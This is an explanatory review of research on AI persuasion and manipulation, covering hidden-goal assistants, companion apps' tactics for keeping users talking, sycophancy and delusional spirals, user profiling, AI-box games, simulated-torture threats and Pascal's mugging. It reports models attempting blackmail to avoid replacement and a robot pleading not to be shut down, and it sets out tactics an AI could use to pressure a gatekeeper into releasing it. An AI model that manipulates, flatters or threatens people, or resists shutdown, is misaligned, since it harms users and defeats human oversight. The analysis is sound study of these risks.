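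In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13 percent with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant in those scenarios, the paper gives 28 percent in its results and 36 percent in its abstract, both well below 60 percent.

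The psychological tactics did not clearly increase the effect of the hidden goal, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. The tactics may have aroused suspicion. In the financial scenarios, 29 percent of people whose assistant used them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called their assistant helpful.

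The assistant with the tactics could choose which to use, and mostly chose pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make the person feel good in 46 percent of its replies and used guilt in 5 percent.

Tests on simulated listeners gave very different results. Yue and colleagues had 13 AI models talk to a version of GPT-4o playing a human user. The simulated user resisted less where the models used more emotional blackmail (a correlation of −0.81) or encouraged more dependence (−0.73). The DeepMind results show little sign that real people give in to guilt so readily. A language model playing a vulnerable character may just reproduce how such characters behave in fiction, so it seems unwise to rely on simulated listeners to learn which emotional tactics work.

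There isn't much evidence, then, that adding emotional pressure to information changes beliefs more than information alone. The experiments on political attitudes suggest the same. But facts were the least effective way to get petition signatures, so feelings may matter more when a persuader wants people to act.

### Keeping people in the conversation

AI companies can profit when users stay in a conversation. Companion apps such as Replika offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn money from subscriptions and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion, and then say it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies contained a manipulative tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz.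 The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. Participants could leave straight away or keep chatting.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
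|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has something more to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretence of physically holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint worked best, and it worked by making people curious. Anger also led people to write more, mostly to object. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept anyone talking, although guilt might matter more in a longer relationship. In the 250 continued conversations they read, three quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent replied politely, as they might to a person.

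In a later experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, and needy or coercive language had the worst effects. A capable persuader that wanted to keep someone's trust for months would probably avoid the cruder tactics. Appealing to curiosity does less harm to trust, and it still prolongs the conversation, which gives the persuader time to make more claims.

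### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Psychologists describe attachment partly as wanting to be near someone and feeling distress when they are gone. According to Harvard D3, a research institute on digital technology, De Freitas thinks users of AI companions show both signs, and also seek comfort and draw security from the companion. But some of the evidence comes from very small samples, including a study of 14 Replika users.

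Much better evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The team made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, talked about itself, and claimed to have emotions and experiences.

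The 2,028 participants, all UK adults, talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed policy. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

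Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended than people with a cold version, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt about 10 points better understood, though that feeling declined as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between liking and wanting, since people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Among all participants, 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and about one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics.

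At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend a little more time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. On average, people weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got many. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 percent felt worse afterward, compared with no more than 3.5 percent for any other version. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although Kirk and colleagues hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. So goodbyes seem to be a better sign of attachment to a daily habit than to warmth.

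Moderate warmth generally had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the most effective level. Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Yet after four weeks, the warm versions had not detectably improved participants' emotional or social wellbeing.

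Some people seem to become much more dependent than this. According to TechWorldBD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*, the AI Security Institute looked at a Reddit community about AI companions with more than two million users. When chatbots went down, some users described anxiety, disrupted sleep and neglected responsibilities, which they called withdrawal symptoms. People who post about an outage are unlikely to be typical users.

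Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether attached users are easier to persuade. It seems likely that they are, and *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) notes that a system could persuade more effectively by using rapport or things it has learned through a relationship. But nobody knows how large the effect would be, and even the generally sceptical *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* calls for more research on long-term influence by companions. The trial did find that after a month with a warm version, people were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect.

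### Sympathy for a machine

A machine can win some sympathy quickly. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues published an experiment in which 85 people did some tasks with a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on. Everyone in the other group switched it off. Those who switched it off despite its plea took longer than the other group.

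Some of the 13 said they felt sorry for the robot or wanted to respect its wishes, while others were curious or worried about doing something wrong. The plea worked without a friendly relationship, and people hesitated longest when the robot had behaved mechanically beforehand, perhaps because they then didn't expect it to plead. Participants lost nothing by leaving it on, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if they had a good reason to shut a system down.

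Knowing how a system works may not be enough protection either. In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. He had long conversations with it about its feelings, its rights and its fear of being turned off, and came to believe it was sentient. He made his claim public in June 2022, and Google suspended and later dismissed him.

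Lemoine said his religious beliefs had shaped his conclusion, and there is no evidence that anyone designed LaMDA to convince him. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. That suggests the effect was rare, at least among technical staff in 2022. But a system might need to convince only one person to get help from inside a company.

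### Invented identities on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give credit to anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

A draft paper reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after widespread anger the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

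The draft didn't separate the effect of the invented identities from that of the arguments, so the identities may have added little. But there is reason to think they would help. First-hand experience is evidence, and readers couldn't check whether the speaker's was real. Many people would also feel cruel questioning a survivor's account, so a false identity can discourage questions that might expose it.

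### Sycophancy and delusional beliefs

A persuader can also win trust by agreeing with people. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model telling users what they want to hear, and training on human approval can encourage it. Sycophancy is a suspected cause in cases where chatbot users, over long conversations, develop delusional beliefs, such as that they have made a world-changing discovery.

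*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who had gone through delusional spirals. The chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant in 37.5 percent of its messages. It often rephrased something the user had said, extended it, and told the user how important it was. Sometimes it dismissed evidence against the belief. The logs can't show that flattery caused the delusions, because they come from people who already had a problem and there is no comparison group.

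*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. In its mathematical model, a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a user who updates his beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule to spiral into delusion. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

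Suppose a man is 60 percent sure that he has found a flaw in a famous theory. A fact chosen at random has a two-thirds chance of favouring his idea if he is right and a one-third chance if he is wrong. Each time he asks, the chatbot looks through ten new facts and mentions one that supports him. Even if he is wrong, it will find such a fact 98 percent of the time. If he treats each fact he hears as randomly chosen, five of them multiply his odds by 32 and make him 98 percent sure he is right.

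If he had started out 40 percent sure there was a flaw, the same chatbot would have given him facts on the other side, and he would have become 98 percent sure there was none. In both cases, the evidence he hears is mostly his own first guess repeated back to him. He would learn more by asking for the facts before saying what he thinks.

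## Predicting and steering one particular listener

The flattering chatbot needed only one fact about its user, the side he already favoured. A persuader with more information about a listener could infer further facts about her, predict her response to each possible message, and send the one it predicted would work best. A good doctor does something like this when she explains the same risk differently to a frightened patient and a curious one. The worry is that a persuader could do this far better than any doctor, and for its own ends.

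### Inferring facts about the listener

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) sums up two years of experiments with more than 80,000 participants. In one experiment, a guessing game, 35 AI models tried to infer hidden information about the people they chatted with. Across 5,060 conversations, the models guessed correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for humans.

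In a talk a year earlier, Gausen, who works at the same institute, called AI systems superhuman at extracting secret information. She was describing deduction games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep information to themselves if they were talking to an AI. "Superhuman" may be accurate in the sense that the AI did better than people did, but a four-point lead is small.

Some facts are much easier to infer. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* reports that even GPT-3.5, now a very old model, could guess a writer's gender with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. Another post, *What gives you away*, describes how Chen and colleagues used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to extract its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. These estimates were very accurate and formed after a single message. Changing them also changed the model's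 behaviour. For instance, if a model estimates that a user is poor, it may leave expensive flights out of its travel suggestions without being asked to.

A persuader can also learn about a listener from outside the conversation. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search online. AI agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate and estimated that a human would have needed a median of 30 hours to produce one. In one case the agent worked out a home address from an email domain that abbreviated the street name and house number. In another it uncovered an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships.

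The persuader can also ask the listener for personal information. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots instructed to collect personal data got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. People who have grown attached to an AI system may volunteer a lot without being asked.

### Predicting what will change her mind

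A persuader can know that a listener is a nurse with two children and still not know which argument will move her. It also needs a model of how her beliefs change, and most persuasion experiments provide poor data for building one. They measure belief once before the conversation and once after it, so they can't show which message changed a participant's belief.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people after every message how much they agreed with a claim. In the standard version, GPT-5 argued against the listener's initial view over four turns, on claims such as "social media are making people stupid". The researchers sorted 84 listeners by how their beliefs changed during the conversation. Of these, 44 hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40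 ended about 44 points closer, typically after moving a long way early on and then drifting part of the way back.

The sorting method always divides people into groups, even if they vary smoothly, and each person discussed only one claim, so the results don't show that there are two kinds of people, the stubborn and the persuadable. Someone who didn't budge on a claim about social media might have moved a lot on another subject. The early movement would still be useful to a persuader, who could tell from the first reply or two whether to carry on or try something else.

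Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of beliefs in which each link represents how strongly one belief supports another. A language model splits the persuader's message into arguments, the network updates the beliefs they bear on, and a language model writes the reply.

Suppose a listener is 40 percent sure that short videos damage people's attention. If they do, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that social media are making people stupid, and if they don't, a 20 percent chance. Overall, she is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 percent, sure that social media are making people stupid. A message that makes her 80 percent sure about attention raises that to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60 percent. Her neighbour is also 40 percent sure that social media are making people stupid, but he sees no connection between attention and stupidity. The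 same message could convince him about short videos and leave his view of social media unchanged. A persuader with an accurate diagram of each listener's beliefs would know to choose a different topic for him.

An AI judge rated how human the transcripts and belief changes looked. The simulated Bayesian listener scored 81 out of 100, about the same as real people (80) and well above an ordinary language model playing a listener (65). This measures only realism, and a simulator could produce believable listeners but wrongly predict what a particular person will think next. The result still adds to the reasons for distrusting ordinary language models as stand-ins for people. The ordinary model's views moved towards even a naive persuader's, while the Bayesian listener's moved slightly away.

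Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested prediction more directly. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on it. The researchers then had leading models predict how far each person's beliefs had shifted. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9 to 25 percent of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts and others underestimated them.

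So present models can partly predict whose views will shift and by how much, but they miss most of the variation. These predictions were also about conversations that had already taken place. A persuader choosing its next message has a harder task, because it must compare how several messages would affect the same person, who will respond to only one of them.

### Steering people through simple games

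The clearest demonstration of the whole mechanism uses no language. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program, which they call an adversary, to push people towards particular choices.

The researchers recorded people playing normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from everything that had happened so far. They then trained the adversary against this network, because training it on people directly would have taken far too many games. The adversary played the network repeatedly and earned a reward whenever the network's moves served the adversary's goal. After training, the researchers had the adversary play against new people. In two of the three games, the network followed each person's moves, and the adversary used the network's running summary of that player to decide what to do next.

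| Game | What the adversary controlled | Players behind the model | New players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two squares | When each square paid out | 484 | 157 | Players picked the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

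In the squares game, the adversary had to give both squares exactly 25 payouts, so it couldn't make the target better, but it controlled the timing. Suppose it can find moments when a player has a 90 percent chance of picking the target. If it schedules all the payouts for such moments, she will collect about 22 or 23 of the target's 25 payouts and only two or three of the other square's, so the target will seem more generous to her. The adversary also adapted to habits. One simulated player tended to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary put the other square's payout on the next turn, when the player had already left.

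In the investment game, a player could give the adversary up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the money, and the adversary decided how much to return. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once the player trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this strategy by training to maximize its total earnings against a model of how people respond to being repaid. The same method can also serve a benign aim. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap.

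The adversary needed an accurate model of its opponent to work well. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but got the network trained on human data to choose it only 58 percent of the time.

It is less clear how much the adversary gained from tracking individuals. In the key-pressing game, it used one fixed strategy for everybody, based on when people tend to make mistakes, and still caused about two extra errors per person. In the squares game, the researchers didn't test a fixed schedule of payouts on people for comparison, so part of the rise from 50 to 70 percent may have come from weaknesses that most players share.

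These settings were also very restricted. The adversary had two to five possible moves at a time, depending on the game. In the squares game, it was the player's only source of feedback, and a smiling face was worth one cent. In conversation, a persuader has countless possible messages, and the listener can ask somebody else.

Later studies came closer to real persuasion. One team modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen answers. This shifted people's answers, and they often noticed nothing odd. The "Levers" study used a reward model to apply a version of this idea to political conversation, with modest gains.

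### Why personalising has added so little

Telling an AI about its listener has not so far made it much more persuasive. In the AI Security Institute's "Levers" study, designed partly to test whether personalisation matters, tailoring added less than 1 percentage point. If predicting individuals were a powerful way to persuade them, this information should have helped much more.

In their review of earlier work, Shen and colleagues report that advertisements can be more persuasive when they match people's psychological traits, but that targeted political messages have had mixed success against generic ones. They also mention debates in which an AI with a little demographic data was markedly more persuasive than humans. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the AI's other advantages.

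A little arithmetic shows what personalising depends on. Suppose half of all listeners respond best to statistics and half to stories. The better kind of message moves a listener 12 points and the worse kind moves her 8. A persuader who sends everybody statistics gets an average of 10. One who guesses each listener's type correctly with probability *a* gains

(*a* − ½) × *d*

where *d* is the difference between the better and the worse message, here 4 points. Perfect knowledge is worth 2 points. Guessing right 57 percent of the time, the rate in the Security Institute's game, is worth 0.28.

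The gain could therefore be small because *a* is low, and poor data could make *a* low. The targeting studies that Shen and colleagues list relied on survey answers, which contain much less information than one of Paleka and colleagues' dossiers. A model could also have good data and use them badly. Knowing a listener's age, religion and job doesn't help if the persuader is wrong about what religious people of that age find convincing. The modest correlations in Shen and colleagues' experiment suggest that models' ideas about this are still rough.

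Or *d* may be small, because the arguments that work best on one person usually work best on others too. This is consistent with the large differences between listeners that Moore and colleagues found. Some people moved much further than others, which would help a campaign decide whom to talk to, but personalising a message helps only if different people respond best to different messages.

The comparison may also understate the benefit of personalization. In any conversation, the listener says what she thinks and the AI answers her, so even the generic version is already fairly personal. In the debunking conversations about conspiracy theories, for example, the AI addressed the exact version of the theory that each person believed. The experiments measure only how much extra facts about the listener add to that.

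Nobody yet knows which explanation is right. If the data or the models are at fault, a far more capable system with a dossier on its judge could be much more persuasive than present results suggest. If people respond alike, better profiling would help it little, unless it could also think of messages that suit one person and nobody else. A good test would give the same persuader a full dossier, a short survey or nothing, and use a more personal subject than national politics. Moore and colleagues already have people discuss their own decisions, such as whether to leave a stressful job, and private facts should matter more there.

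### Messages that might hijack a listener

The extreme case of steering is a cognitive exploit, a hypothetical input (not necessarily an argument) that takes over human thinking the way a software exploit takes over a program.

People take the idea seriously largely because neural networks do have this weakness. A typical image classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers, the colour values of the pixels. Suppose it is given a picture of a dog, and changing any one of these numbers by a single step, too little for anyone to see, shifts its score for "cat" by 0.001. If an attacker changes every number by one step in the direction that raises the score, the score goes up by 150. The network then classifies the picture as a cat with very high confidence, even though a person can still easily see that it is a dog.

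An attacker may try to cause any mistake or a particular wrong answer. *Adversarial attacks in deep learning* explains that the attacker can spread tiny changes over a whole image or make a large, visible change to one patch of it.

Such images slightly affect people too. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. Alterations designed to fool neural networks made people more likely to choose the wrong one. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure and showed people two altered copies of a picture, asking, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. In another experiment, images meant to cause any mistake misled people more often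 than images meant to cause a specific one, which suggests that confusing people is easier than controlling them.

None of this shows that a hijacking message exists. The people in these experiments made a forced choice about a trivial question, with nothing at stake, and the pictures shifted their answers only a little. Making an engineer hand over a password by showing them a paragraph would require a far stronger effect. The nearest thing to a true exploit of the human brain is probably flashing light. In 1997 an episode of *Pokémon* sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital, many of them with seizures. But a seizure only disrupts the brain, and an attacker who wants obedience needs much more precise control.

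The experiments don't show that hijacking messages are impossible either. The researchers tested people with pictures designed to fool neural networks. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did much worse when its training opponent was unlike its real one, so pictures designed with a good model of human vision might likewise work better than these did. Researchers have also tried only a tiny fraction of the possible messages. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 ways to fill a hundred-word note. That number would be the same even if no note could work, so it isn't evidence that one does, but it does make the failure to find one so far weak evidence that none exists.

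An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy of it millions of times and see exactly how it fails. Nobody can copy a person this way, so a superintelligence looking for a cognitive exploit would have to test candidate messages on a model of its listener, and a message that hijacked the model might not work on the listener.

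## Threats, bargains and appeals to enormous stakes

A persuader can sway a listener without interfering with her reasoning if it can change the consequences of her choice. It can threaten her with harm if she refuses or offer her a reward if she agrees. Either can work on someone who has checked every fact, because her decision also depends on what she could gain or lose. AI models have already tried threats in tests. LawAI describes an Anthropic experiment in which nearly all of 16 leading models, working in simulated companies, were willing to attempt blackmail to avoid being replaced.

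### The AI-box games

Boxing an AI means running it on sealed hardware whose only link to the world is a text channel to its operators. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a box would contain even a superintelligence, because the operator could always refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI and persuade the operator to let him out.

The two players type to each other in private for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by being illogical or stepping out of character. The AI player can lie, and decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and both treat it as real. But the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper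 into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. An AI player who fails pays the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome.

Yudkowsky won both of those games against people who had said they couldn't imagine losing. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports playing three more after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

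Other people have had mixed results. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes losing two paid games in 2013, which left him with three wins and three losses overall. He won one game as the gatekeeper, by persuading the AI player to stay in the box. More recently, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer called Datawitch described giving in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours.

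| AI player | Games | Wins for the AI player |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later games for more money | 3 | 1 |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, but not all |
| Tuxedage, the two paid games | 2 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 |

### What the games can show

Yudkowsky designed the game to test the claim that nothing an AI typed could make a determined person release it. One honest loss by a determined person counts heavily against that claim.

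The games also suggest that people are bad at judging their own resistance. Datawitch couldn't imagine losing to anyone of roughly equal ability. Tuxedage's two paying opponents put their chances of losing at 2 percent and under 1 percent. Both won, but both said the game had been close, and one concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. Tuxedage wondered, though, whether they said this only to justify the $300 each had paid to play.

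Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret so that people couldn't read one and decide that they would have held out, and Datawitch said things in the game that nobody would want to publish. This secrecy makes it hard to know how honest the losses were. A gatekeeper might give in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or take a bribe, and outsiders would see the same result. Yudkowsky says he used no bribe and no special trick. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested a sensible compromise, that a trusted third party read the conversation and report only whether there was a bribe, a deliberate loss or anything similar.

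Even a gatekeeper who loses honestly knows that it is a game and that no dangerous system will escape. *About the AI box experiment* objects that Yudkowsky showed only that he could get someone to post a message saying they had let him out. Two other commenters on Datawitch's post each offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they would win as gatekeeper. An AI player with a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning would profit from such a bet on average. Yudkowsky won one of his three games for more money and lost the other two, his only defeats. Three games are too few to separate the effect of money from luck.

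The published games don't give a reliable success rate either. One commenter had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and suspected that others had done the same. If AI players won only 5 percent of 1,000 games, and people reported every AI win but just a tenth of the AI losses, the public record would show 50 wins and 95 losses, an apparent success rate of 34 percent.

Yudkowsky calls the results of these games "strictly anecdotal evidence". It's unclear whether a real superintelligence would find its gatekeeper easier or harder to persuade than the human players did. It would be far more capable than any of them, might have months instead of hours, and could use trickery that the rules forbid. But a real gatekeeper could consult colleagues, test the cancer cure or walk away, which the rules also forbid. The games test one isolated person's resolve, and a laboratory can choose not to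 depend on that.

### A threat to simulate the listener

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 forum post *The AI in a box boxes you* describes a threat that an AI could make without any access to the outside world. The AI tells its gatekeeper that unless she releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of her and torture them. In case she doesn't care about copies, it adds that each one will live through exactly her last five minutes, including this conversation, and that it will torture only those who refuse to release it. She then has to consider whether she is one of the copies and would be tortured for refusing.

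If there are *N* copies and one original, and nothing in anyone's experience tells them apart, it seems that she should give a probability of

N / (N + 1)

to being a copy. With a million copies, that is 99.9999 percent.

Elga makes the philosophical case for this formula in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, Dr. Evil is safe in a moon base when he receives a message saying that a perfect duplicate of him now exists on Earth and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

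Elga uses another case to argue that Dr. Evil's memories of being Dr. Evil do not settle whether he is Dr. Evil. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake Al, and otherwise they wake the duplicate. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al but has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still think there is a 10 percent chance that it landed heads. He should therefore be only 10 percent sure that he is Al.

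Suppose both men wake up, and one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says this puts him in the same position as before, so he should still give heads a 10 percent chance. That follows only if he thought he was equally likely to be either man. If he had been 90 percent sure he was Al, the news should have raised his estimate for heads to 50 percent.

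Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles treat uncertainty as risk, since having no idea which person you are is different from knowing that the odds are even. Other critics think the coin argument is circular.

But the gatekeeper can accept Elga's principle and still resist the threat. Dr. Evil knows that the people who wrote to him never lie, whereas she has only the AI's word for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it really has made the copies. If it claims a million, her chance of being a copy is

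0.001 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001

which is just under 1 in 1,000. If it claims a billion, the answer hardly changes. Beyond the first few copies, almost everything depends on whether the AI is telling the truth, and claiming more copies doesn't make that any likelier.

This calculation assumes that her doubt about the AI's honesty stays at 1 in 1,000 however many copies it claims. Elga applies his principle only to people in the same possible world. A broader rule would make you as likely to be a deceived brain in a vat as to be living your ordinary life, and he rejects it as absurd. Some philosophers, however, think a hypothesis is more probable if it implies that more people are in your situation, and on their view a larger *N* would help the AI.

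There are practical reasons to put the 1 in 1,000 much lower. An AI that knows its gatekeeper only through a text channel would have very little information to copy her from. And if it could copy her perfectly, it could make better use of the copies by testing arguments on them until one worked.

She also has to decide what to do if she believes the threat. Releasing the AI would free a system that has just said it tortures people to get its way. If she is a copy, her answer can't release the AI, but the original reasons the same way she does, so if the copies give in, the original probably will too. If the copies are real and she cares about them, refusing is hard because they may be tortured. It may still be better than releasing a system that could then threaten the whole world.

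Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could protect himself by making hundreds of copies in advance and arranging to have them tortured if they surrender. His enemies could respond by making thousands, and he could then make millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who had made more.

### Pascal's mugging

A persuader can also try to win with a claim the listener thinks is almost certainly false. *Pascal's mugging*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to a 2007 post by Yudkowsky. A mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he isn't paid. The listener doesn't believe him, but she can't be completely certain he is lying.

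Suppose she gives his threat a probability of 10^-20, one in a hundred billion billion, and he says that 10^30 lives are at stake. The expected number of lives lost if she refuses is

10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^10

or ten billion, more than the population of the Earth. If she decides on reflection that the threat is a million times less likely, the figure is still 10,000 lives, and the mugger can restore it to ten billion by adding six zeros to his claim.

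Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. As *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recounts, the mugger asks for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, which gives him an expected gain of 100 days for the one he gives up.

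One response is that the mugger might just as easily kill all those people because she paid, but this removes the reason to pay only if the two possibilities are almost exactly equally likely. If the mugger is 0.1 percent less likely to kill them because she paid than because she refused, paying still saves ten million lives in expectation.

Making the probability depend on the claim is more promising. A liar can easily add zeros, so a bigger number should usually make the listener more suspicious, but her suspicion has to grow fast enough to offset the larger stakes. Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" that guarantees it does. If 10^30 people's lives depend on one person's choice, at most one in 10^30 of them can be the person choosing. So before hearing any evidence, the listener should treat the idea that she is that person as 10^30 times less likely than she otherwise would. That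 cuts the expected loss from 10^10 lives to 10^-20, and each zero the mugger adds makes the penalty ten times larger.

The penalty would also stop someone who really was in that position from learning that she was. To overcome it, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10^30, which is roughly what a hundred independent facts would provide if each were twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky criticised the penalty because it might dismiss claims that are probable enough to deserve attention.

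A listener could instead limit how much any outcome can matter, which philosophers call bounded utility. Suppose nothing counts for more than a trillion (10^12) lives. A 10^-20 chance of the worst possible outcome is then as bad as losing one hundred-millionth of a life. If she would spend $10 million to save a life, avoiding that loss is worth 10 cents to her, so she keeps her five dollars.

With this limit, she has to treat 10^30 deaths as no worse than 10^12. She would rather save a trillion people for certain than take a 99 percent chance of saving a billion billion times as many. The limit also protects her only against very improbable claims. If she thinks there is a one in a billion chance that a mugger is telling the truth, she could still face an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

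She could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million, but small risks add up. If a society took ten million separate risks, each with a one in two million chance of disaster, a disaster would be almost certain, even though every risk fell below the cut-off.

Some muggers can't be dismissed as obvious frauds. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and doesn't claim to have magic powers. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity might last and on the tiny chance that an everyday act could change its future. An AI system that wanted more freedom could make a similar case with better estimates. The listener should ask why it chose these improbable consequences, since a persuader who can choose among countless remote possibilities will mention the ones that favour it.

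### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 Roko, a member of the forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to bring it about. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it, because on Roko's argument, just learning about the threat puts a person in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which helped to make it famous.

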